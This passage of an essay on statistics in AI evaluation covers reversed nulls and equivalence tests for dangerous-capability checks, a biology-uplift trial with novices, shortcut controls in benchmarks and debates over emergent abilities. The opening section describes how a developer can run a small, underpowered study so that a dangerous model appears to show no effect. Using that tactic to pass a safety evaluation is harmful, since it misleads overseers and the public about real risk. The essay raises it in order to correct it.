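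With a dangerous ability, by contrast, missing it is often worse than a false alarm. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would help untrained people make a biological weapon. A false alarm might lead to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, while a missed danger could lead to deaths. Yet if the null is "the model gives no help", a small, noisy study will usually fail to reject it, so a developer who wants to report no significant effect has a reason to run a small study.

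The remedy is to reverse the null to "the model gives at least this much help", so that the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it. A small study still usually fails to reject the null, but that failure no longer looks reassuring. The same choice of null arises when developers set thresholds for how much a model speeds up AI research.

This null isn't a pseudo-null, because it is exact enough to test and is chosen based on the consequences of being wrong, not for its simplicity. Failing to reject it means that the developer hasn't yet ruled out the danger, not that the model is dangerous. That may still be a good reason to keep safeguards in place.

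### How equivalence and non-inferiority tests work

Medical researchers already use reversed nulls in equivalence tests, such as the generic-drug tests described earlier. Any trial could miss a tiny difference between two drugs, so researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. If the margin is five points of blood pressure, they have to reject both "at least five points higher" and "at least five points lower".

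With each test at the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The drugs pass if the interval runs from −2 to 4 but fail if it runs from −2 to 7, even though the second interval includes zero and an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

A non-inferiority test is one-sided. Its null is that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least the margin. Researchers use it when the new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, and they want to check that it isn't much less effective.

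For a dangerous ability, the developer needs a one-sided test in the other direction, to show that the model helps people by less than the margin. The test doesn't need to rule out that the model hinders them.

The choice of null matters on the 100-question test. Suppose the questions measure dangerous knowledge and experts decide that a true accuracy of 35% would be worrying. For the developer to reject "the accuracy is 35% or more" at the 5% level, the model must answer 26 or fewer questions correctly.

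| Score out of 100 | Null: the model is guessing | Null: its true accuracy is at least 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 or lower | not rejected | rejected |
| 27 to 32 | not rejected | not rejected |
| 33 or higher | rejected | not rejected |

If a model scores 30, the developer hasn't shown either that it has the knowledge or that it lacks it. A model that was only guessing would score 26 or lower just 64% of the time. The developer would need around 140 questions to raise that to about 80%.

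The margin is the most vulnerable part of such a test. A developer can clear a dangerous model if the margin is too wide, but no affordable study could clear a harmless one if it is very narrow. Before anyone sees the results, the people setting the margin need to decide how much help from the model would be harmful. Preferably, they shouldn't be the people who want to release it.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

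Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a large randomised trial of help from language models. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks without human guidance. They assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers switched off.

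The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value for the null hypothesis that the models gave no help was 0.76, far from significant.

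Someone worried about biological weapons would care more about whether the trial ruled out a large effect. The method that Hong and colleagues used for their interval can also test reversed nulls, and applying it to their figures gives the last three p-values in this table. These p-values are approximate because only nine people completed the sequence.

| Null hypothesis about access to language models | p-value |
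|---|---|
| It does not raise the completion rate | 0.76 |
| It raises the rate at least 1.5 times | 0.16 |
| It raises the rate at least twofold | 0.07 |
| It raises the rate at least threefold | 0.01 |

At the 5% level, the trial rules out a threefold increase but not a twofold one. A developer could therefore claim a pass with a margin of three chosen in advance, but not with a margin of two.

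The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers later calculated that if the models doubled the odds of success, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the combined results from all the tasks. It estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that language models helped at all was 85.5%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a one in eight chance that they at least doubled the success rate. This analysis was chosen after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the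 planned one. It points to a modest benefit but does not exclude a twofold one.

The trial was a superiority trial, designed to detect a benefit, and nobody had specified a margin for ruling one out. The summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is therefore a little too strong if readers take it to mean that the trial excluded a substantial increase.

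If the true completion rate were 6.6% with or without language models, a trial would need about 750 people, roughly five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. If the rate were 18.8%, about 230 would be enough. Researchers could therefore save a lot of money by measuring something that more people achieve, provided it is still informative about the danger. Hong and colleagues had some success with this when they looked at partial progress. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and the estimated probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

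Even a precise result would apply only to the models and people in the trial. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and 40% of the people who could use them never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. To clear a newer model, a developer would have to reject the reversed null in a trial of that model, with users who knew how to get the most out of it.

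## Baselines that stand for rival explanations

A score above chance can still come from memorised answers, a cue in the wording or some other shortcut. To test for a shortcut, researchers need a control, a version of the test where either the shortcut or the ability can't help. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst used this method on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, neither of which would have stopped a horse that could really do arithmetic.

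Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that a benchmark is invalid if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it. Researchers can check this by building such a system, or by removing the part of the test that the ability would need and measuring the score again.

### Options without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed four language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The biggest gap was on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where Llama-2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers but a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

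A developer can use the same control on a single model's score. Suppose the new model in the running example scored 60 out of 100 with the full items and 42 with only the options. It answers 37 items correctly both ways, 23 only when it sees the question, and five only when it doesn't. If seeing the question made no difference, each of the 28 items with different results would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least this favourable to the full version would happen about once in 2,200 attempts. The developer can therefore reject the hypothesis that the options alone explain the score. But, as with the word-matching program in the previous section, the score of 42 doesn't mean that shortcuts account for 42 of the 60 points.

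A model that picks the right option without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues asked models to judge each option separately as true or false. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options. The researchers also had Llama-2 guess the missing ARC question and then answer its own guess. In 43 sampled cases where it picked the right option and its question made sense, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original, compared with none in the sampled cases where it picked a wrong option.

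Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. All scored well above random when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. The researchers read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while working on ARC. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to infer the missing question. A model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one.

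A written explanation may not show how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat these explanations as soft evidence. However, in some checks, they found that the explanations revealed cues they had planted in the options.

The researchers also show how to repair a question. One item asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, also asks models to guess the missing question, to separate harmful shortcuts from the more legitimate strategy of inferring the question from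 the options.

### Word associations

Another control gives the model only a fragment of the question, with too little information to answer it. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, describes how this control exposed problems with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge from 2012. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too small, and the model must identify what is too small. A paired item replaces "small" with "large", which changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy.

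A model that always chose "suitcase" would get exactly one of the two right, so the pairing protects against a preference for one noun, but not against associations that change with the adjective. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a model only needs to associate racecars with speed to answer correctly, and it can get the twin right by associating buses with slowness. More than 10% of the original items had simple solutions of this type. Language models were scoring over 90% on the challenge by 2020.

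Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for such associations in 2021 by giving language models two kinds of sentence fragment. One left out both nouns, as in "doesn't fit into because it's too large". The other left out the first half of the sentence. Neither gives any reason to prefer the trophy or the suitcase, yet the models scored above chance. Some items were therefore solvable by association, but the models may not have solved the full sentences that way.

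Researchers can also remove the items that a simple association solves. WinoGrande, a larger successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, filtered its items automatically and found that models did substantially worse on those that remained. Filtering makes the test harder for any system that relies on the associations the filter detects, but a stronger model may find others.

### When a shortcut test finds nothing

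A benchmark may contain a shortcut even if a model given only part of each question scores at chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, proved this by building such a benchmark from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In SNLI, a model has to classify the second sentence as following from the first (entailment), contradicting it, or doing neither (neutral). The researchers added one code letter to each sentence, and the two letters together revealed the answer.

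| Letter in the first sentence | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each of the three answers appears once in every row and every column. If the nine letter combinations are equally common, a model that sees only one letter can average at most one correct answer in three, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding any of the words.

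Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model given only the second sentence got 70.1% right. When it was also given the last noun of the first sentence, its score rose to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the questions it had missed. The extra noun was often useless to a human reader. In one example, the noun "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because people near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

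A paper should report exactly which part of the question its control removed. An experiment can support the claim that a model can't answer from the options alone, but showing that the benchmark has no shortcuts would require testing every possible shortcut, which Feng and colleagues consider infeasible.

### Memorised answers

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised answers by removing the information it would need to choose between the options any other way. Balepur and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the letter of the right answer when the four options were blank, when all four were the right answer, and when no options were shown. Only a model that had seen the item with its answer letter could do this reliably. The models beat the majority-class baseline in only one case, and barely.

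A control that blanks out the answer options is good at detecting whether a model has memorised the letter of the right answer, but it misses other types of memory. A model that remembers the words of the right answer but not its letter gains nothing from four blank options, although that memory would help on the real test. The control would also miss memorisation if the model had seen the options in a different order during training.

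Rewriting the questions tests for more kinds of memorization, provided the changes are large enough. Ivanova warns that replacing "trophy" with "prize" in the Winograd sentence may not be enough, because the two words are so closely associated. Mitchell describes a related problem that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model can answer even a new question by piecing together an answer from similar questions in its training data.

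If rewriting the questions introduces an unusual format or an extra step, a fall in the score is only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Untrained networks

Some emergence claims are about what happens inside a model. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to predict the coordinates of places from language models' activity as the models read the places' names. In an early version of their paper, they claimed that the models had learned literal maps of the world, but the revised version was more cautious.

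A probe can recover a fact from a network that has learned nothing, because the fact may already be in the network's inputs. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* with a small, untrained neural network. They gave it information about places, including noisy coordinates, along with many random numbers. A probe of the network's activity produced a rough but recognisable world map, even for places not used to fit the probe.

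The demonstration is less damaging to Gurnee and Tegmark's result than it looks, because the untrained network received coordinates that were off by only about five degrees, whereas the language models received names. The word "Paris" doesn't contain a latitude, so something else has to link the name to the location. A closer control would be an untrained copy of the same language model, reading the same names. If a probe worked equally well on that copy, the researchers couldn't credit the map to training. If it worked only on the trained model, training must have added information about location, though that information might not amount to a world model.

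A second experiment by Altmeyer and colleagues tested what a successful probe was responding to. They fitted probes to predict inflation from the activity of a language model that other researchers had trained to classify US central bank statements. The probes did about as well as simple forecasts based on past values. The researchers then wrote sentences about growing or shrinking bird populations, which should have no bearing on consumer prices. The probe still tended to predict higher inflation when the populations grew and lower inflation when they shrank.

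This rules out the probe responding only to the economic meaning of a sentence. But the effect was somewhat weaker for birds than for prices, so the model's activity may have partly distinguished the two. The researchers would need to test that difference directly.

Altmeyer and colleagues describe artificial general intelligence as the alternative hypothesis. Their null hypothesis is that a model's outputs merely result from an algorithm integrating qualities of its training data. This is too vague to predict a score, and it could also be true of a generally intelligent model, so it is closer to a pseudo-null than to the controls in their experiments.

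### Base models with examples

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it to respond usefully to requests, which is called instruction tuning. If a tuned model can do something that its base model apparently can't, the tuning may have created a new ability or just made an existing one easier to use.

Language models can often pick up a task from worked examples in their prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers argue that many supposedly emergent abilities are really in-context learning, and that instruction tuning lets models use it without being shown examples. The control for this explanation is to give the base model worked examples in its prompt.

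*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tested part of this idea by instruction-tuning 90 models of different families and sizes. The tuned models' performance correlated significantly with that of their base models when the base models had examples in their prompts. The researchers suggest that the original training data limits which tasks a model can solve, even after tuning.

The result counts against the idea that instruction tuning creates fundamentally different abilities, but a correlation can't rule out a large improvement. If three base models scored 30, 40 and 50 with examples, and their tuned versions scored 50, 60 and 70, the correlation would be perfect even though tuning added 20 points to each score. Some tasks are also harder than others for almost any model, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of model used different methods.

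The control also can't refute every emergence claim. If a large base model can learn a task from examples and a smaller one can't, the larger model has an ability the smaller one lacks. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, suggest that in-context learning may even depend on reasoning by analogy, since the model has to identify what the examples have in common with the new problem. If so, attributing a model's success on analogy problems to in-context learning wouldn't rule out analogical reasoning.

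Researchers sometimes use the opposite control, testing a base model without examples. If the model fails, the ability seems to depend on in-context learning or tuning, but the prompt may not have made the task clear. Mitchell cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who found that several small models gave appropriate probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences but did badly when asked to judge them explicitly.

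### The dispute over analogical reasoning

The longest exchange over such controls began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which reported that GPT-3 had acquired an emergent ability to solve analogy problems without worked examples. The paper compared GPT-3's scores on four kinds of problem with those of people, mostly students.

In a letter-string problem, the solver sees a change to one row of letters and has to make the matching change to another row. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In the Digit Matrices, a text version of a well-known visual intelligence test, the solver has to find the rule behind a grid of numbers. Webb and colleagues invented these matrices for the study so that GPT-3 could not have seen them before.

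GPT-3 did better than the students on both the matrices and the letter strings. When it had to write its own answers, its odds of being right were 1.88 times theirs on the matrices and 1.76 times theirs on the letter strings. The chance of guessing these answers correctly was practically zero, so guessing was not a serious explanation for its success. The study did use chance as an explicit null for another task, which was to choose which of two stories was more analogous to a third. GPT-3 beat 50% overall (p = 0.0005), but not significantly when the stories were about different subjects (p = 0.065). The students clearly outperformed it on this task.

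These results reject guessing and support the claim that GPT-3 could match students on several tests. They are much weaker evidence that the ability was emergent, in the sense of being absent from earlier models. Webb and colleagues note that earlier versions of GPT-3 did well on some of the tasks.

#### Altered alphabets

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in 2023 that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems on the internet. They wrote letter-string problems using a scrambled alphabet that began "x y l k w b f z t" and later ran "j r q a h v g m". In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f. So if "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", then "k w b f" should become "k w b t". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on problems like these.

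Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran similar tests, some with letters moved around and others with the alphabet replaced by symbols such as % and &. Mitchell reports that people solved these variants about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. She and Lewis also varied the matrices and story problems and found the same pattern in most cases.

The null at this stage was that changing the alphabet makes no difference to performance. The researchers could reject it for the models, which is good evidence that the models' skill was less robust than people's. It is weaker evidence that the models had been relying on similar problems in their training data, because scrambling the alphabet makes the problems less familiar but also forces the solver to look up each letter's position in an unfamiliar list.

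#### Counting as a new rival

Webb and colleagues focused their reply on this second effect. They argued that language models of the time were bad at counting, so the models may have understood the analogies but miscounted positions in the alphabet. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find the letters' positions.

Without the tool, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. With it, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.50). With the tool, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 60 problems whose rule involved adjacent letters and 30 of the 60 whose rule involved letters two places apart. Some of its failures fit the counting explanation. It got nine out of ten problems of one type wrong, each time because it assumed the gap between letters was one instead of using code to measure it.

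In their reply, Webb and colleagues also checked for memorisation, because the newer GPT-4 might have been trained on Hodel and West's problems. They tested it with the tool on a different scrambled alphabet. They also tested an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before Hodel and West published, without the tool. Neither change made a significant difference (p = 0.52 and p = 0.12).

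These non-significant results deserve some caution. With 120 problems, the margin of error on GPT-4's accuracy is about nine points either way, so there could be a noticeable gap even though GPT-4 was described as "on par with human participants". The 17-point drop between the two kinds of rule wasn't significant either (p = 0.07). An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance would have been a better way to show that GPT-4 matched people.

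The main difficulty is that the instructions changed along with the tool. The researchers told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no tool, but they dropped that instruction when it had one, and GPT-4 then usually wrote out its reasoning step by step. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra reasoning instead of better counting. A version that could write out its reasoning but not run code would have separated the two explanations.

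Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also asked the models directly which letter came next, or just before, in each altered alphabet. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time on average, which counts against the simplest version of the counting explanation. But solving an analogy requires finding several letters at once and sometimes moving two places, which might be harder for a model.

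A critic could also argue that the tool reintroduces the original rival explanation. Once the code has turned letters into positions, "q a h v" and "q a h m" become "12 13 14 15" and "12 13 14 17", and number sequences like these are much more familiar from training data than sequences from a scrambled alphabet. GPT-4 still had to select this conversion and apply the rule, so its success took more than recall, but it may not show that GPT-4 can reason directly about unfamiliar sequences.

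#### What the exchange settled

The experiments with code show that failure on altered alphabets did not mean GPT-4 couldn't solve such problems. They don't show that GPT-3 was reasoning by analogy in 2022. Difficulty with counting letters can't explain why models were also less robust than people on many of the story problems.

Scoring can also mark a valid analogy as wrong. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors with the tool followed a valid rule that wasn't the intended one. In one problem, "x k l y w" became "x y l k w". The intended rule was to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. For "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h", which is scored as correct, and swapping gives "h a q r j", which is scored as wrong. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, about 39% of people's errors were of this kind, a share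 similar to GPT-4's.

These scores are all out of date. The original study used a 2022 version of GPT-3, and the reply used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. Current models may solve the same puzzles easily, but a high score would again raise the question of memorisation, because the problems and many of the answers have been public for years.

### Shuffled choices in groups of models

Some emergence claims are about groups of models that seem to coordinate in ways their members can't manage alone. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the record of what each model did, but the result depends heavily on how they shuffle it.

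Suppose two models each choose red or blue in 100 rounds, and make the same choice in 82 of them. Their instructions favour red for the first 50 rounds and blue for the rest, and each model independently follows the instructions 90% of the time. On average, they would then match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of rounds without either influencing the other.

| Shuffle | What it preserves | What it destroys | Expected matches |
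|---|---|---|---|
| One model's choices across all 100 rounds | How often each model chooses each colour | Any response to the partner, and the change at half-time | 50 |
| One model's choices within each half | The colour counts in each half | Any response to the partner from round to round | 82 |
| Partners swapped between games with the same instructions | Each model's full sequence of choices | Any response to its own partner | 82 |

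82 matches would have a p-value below one in a billion against the first shuffle. A researcher could easily mistake this for strong evidence of coordination, when it only shows that both models changed colour halfway through. The other two shuffles keep that change, so 82 matches is not unusual against them, which is the correct result.

Shuffling within each half can also hide real coordination. If the models had agreed to switch colours after round 50, the switch would also appear in the shuffled data and be counted as part of the baseline, much as the ecologists' constraints could include the effects of competition in theirs. Swapping partners avoids this problem if different pairs would switch at different times, but it requires several games with the same instructions and can't detect a convention that every pair adopts.

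### Choosing controls in advance

Ivanova recommends that researchers list the ways a model could reach the right answer before they design the control conditions. The list should include strategies that people don't use, since a model may rely on statistical patterns in text that no human would notice. She also recommends using several tests that differ in content and format. A model that does well on 20 varied tests of logical reasoning is more likely to have the ability than one that does well on a single test, because the same shortcut is unlikely to work on all 20.

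Some of her advice is impossible to follow with commercial models, because outside researchers usually can't search the training data for test questions or check whether the developer trained the model on the task. For basic research she would give priority to open models, where such checks are possible. Researchers making claims about closed models have to rely more on new questions.

Mitchell also wants researchers to look beyond accuracy at how a model gets its answers. Her group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, the rule they gave was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about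 90% for people.

In the remaining cases, the models' rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. For example, on a puzzle about horizontal and vertical orientation, o3 stated a rule that ignored orientation and didn't fit the examples, but it happened to give the right grid. Counting only correct grids would have overstated how often the models understood the puzzles as intended. When the researchers showed the models pictures instead of text, a model sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because it had misjudged something like the size of the grid.

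Mitchell illustrates how long such work can take with research on babies. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helpful scenes, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second group's puppets may not have looked as if they were trying to climb. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

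## Testing for sudden jumps as models grow

The null hypothesis for a claim that an ability appeared suddenly is that models improve smoothly with size. A score far above chance doesn't rule this out. Researchers have to work out how smooth improvement would look on the metric they use (the rule that turns a model's answers into a score), because some metrics turn steady progress into a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

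### How a metric can produce a jump

Suppose a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, and an answer is scored as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the expected accuracy is p^L. For a ten-token answer, accuracy is about 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, and 35% when p is 0.9. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore adds about 24 percentage points, more than twice the gain from raising it from 0.5 to 0.8.

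Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arise this way. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls smoothly as a power of its size. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants with α negative, then

loss per token = (N/c)^α,

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

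accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L · (N/c)^α).

They use this formula as an illustration and acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent. The table applies the formula to a made-up family of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of getting a token right | 50% | 71% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
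| Wrong tokens out of ten | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All ten tokens right | 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 42% | 65% |
| All twenty tokens right | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 42% |

The last row is the row above it shifted one column to the right. Under this formula, longer answers delay the rise in accuracy but don't make it steeper on the usual logarithmic scale for model size. The steepness depends on how fast the loss falls, so the null is testable, because accuracy could rise faster than this formula predicts from the loss.

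Multiple-choice scoring can also create jumps. A model scores 1 on a question if it gives the right option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. On a two-option question, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. If the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

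Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and found that the models improved smoothly. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

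This is fairly strong evidence, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But four models are too few to show much about the shape of a curve.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines which metrics produce jumps on BIG-Bench. It looks for possible jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Scores that jump at the end, such as 25, 26, 27 and 60, give 35, while scores that rise steadily, such as 25, 37, 48 and 60, give about 3. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list hand-annotated by Jason Wei, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring.

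If jumps came only from the tasks and the models, they should appear on most reasonable metrics. But the 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, because the most common metrics would probably have the most jumps anyway.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and ten model families. Multiplying these gives around 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million), so some would probably show apparent jumps by chance.

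Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a strict cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps in classifying handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

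These experiments show that a harsh metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. They don't show that any particular real jump came about this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Zero out of fifty

A short test can make the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time. On 50 questions, it has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of scoring zero. A score of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. So when researchers report that small models are "at chance" on a task where guessing almost never works, they may have used too few questions to detect a low success rate.

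The limited resolution of a small test adds to the effect of the metric. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table gets 3% of ten-token answers right, but it would score zero on a 50-question test about one time in five.

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, beat chance on both tasks. Detecting a weaker ability takes many more questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a researcher needs 149 questions if the true success rate is 2%, and about 300,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

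### Sampling until success

Writing 300,000 questions is impractical, but a model can attempt the same question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept sampling answers from a model until r of them passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually gave up after 100,000 attempts.

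Testing a model only until its first success takes fewer attempts than waiting for several successes, but it gives a biased estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 1% and K is the number of attempts made, the estimate 1/K averages almost 5%, because a few lucky early successes pull it up. Continuing until the r-th success, with r of at least 2, and estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids this bias.

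Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. On several tasks, the rates followed the formula

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α)),

where α is now positive. This is the earlier accuracy formula with the answer length absorbed into c. The researchers fitted it to the six smaller models and predicted the score of the largest.

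| Task | Training data | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming problems) | Code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | Code and text | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emojis | Code and text | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The paper's headline result, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. The prediction for the film task, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, was 19% too high. The predictions in the table come from a method that fits each question separately and uses the model's loss to help with hard questions. A simpler fit to the average score predicted 6.55% for the first row.

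On the three-digit sums from the first section, accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Fitted to the first two points, the same formula predicts 72% for the third, or between 60% and 83% allowing for rounding. This famous jump is therefore about what smooth improvement would produce under exact-match scoring. The three points are consistent with the formula but too few to confirm it.

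Hu and colleagues tested eight other tasks in which a model has to copy an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the formula, which they call accelerated emergence.

Having many steps doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula but some improve faster than others, overall success rises more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it had more adjustable parameters. They admit they tested the idea only superficially, and each of these tasks had just 20 test questions.

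Their method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a guesser soon passes.

### When the exact answer matters

Wei thinks emergence still matters even when a metric is smooth. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, the useful answer is 38. 37 is closer than −2.591, but we learn little about whether the model can add by giving 37 partial credit.

A user who needs every token of a ten-token answer to be right will see a big change when the model's accuracy on each token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even if the model has improved steadily. A developer can fairly say that the model became useful quickly, but would need more evidence to say that something changed abruptly inside it.

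Wei's second reply is that a smooth metric found after a jump might not have predicted it. He and his colleagues had seen small models' loss improve while their scores stayed flat, but they couldn't forecast from this when the scores would rise. He considered it an open question whether anyone could. Hu and colleagues partly answered that question with their predictions, but only for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

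Prediction is harder for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty to changes in the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose the probability a model gives the right option rises from 30% to 40% as it grows, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 20% to 45%. The model has improved on the smooth metric, the probability of the right option, but now gets the question wrong. To predict its score, a researcher has to predict both probabilities.

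Wei also points to tasks where metrics expected to improve smoothly don't. On a task that converts text between ordinary English spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink. On others, metrics that award partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. In some cases, scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. The formula p^L can't fall if p keeps rising, so the simple version of the metric null fails in those cases.

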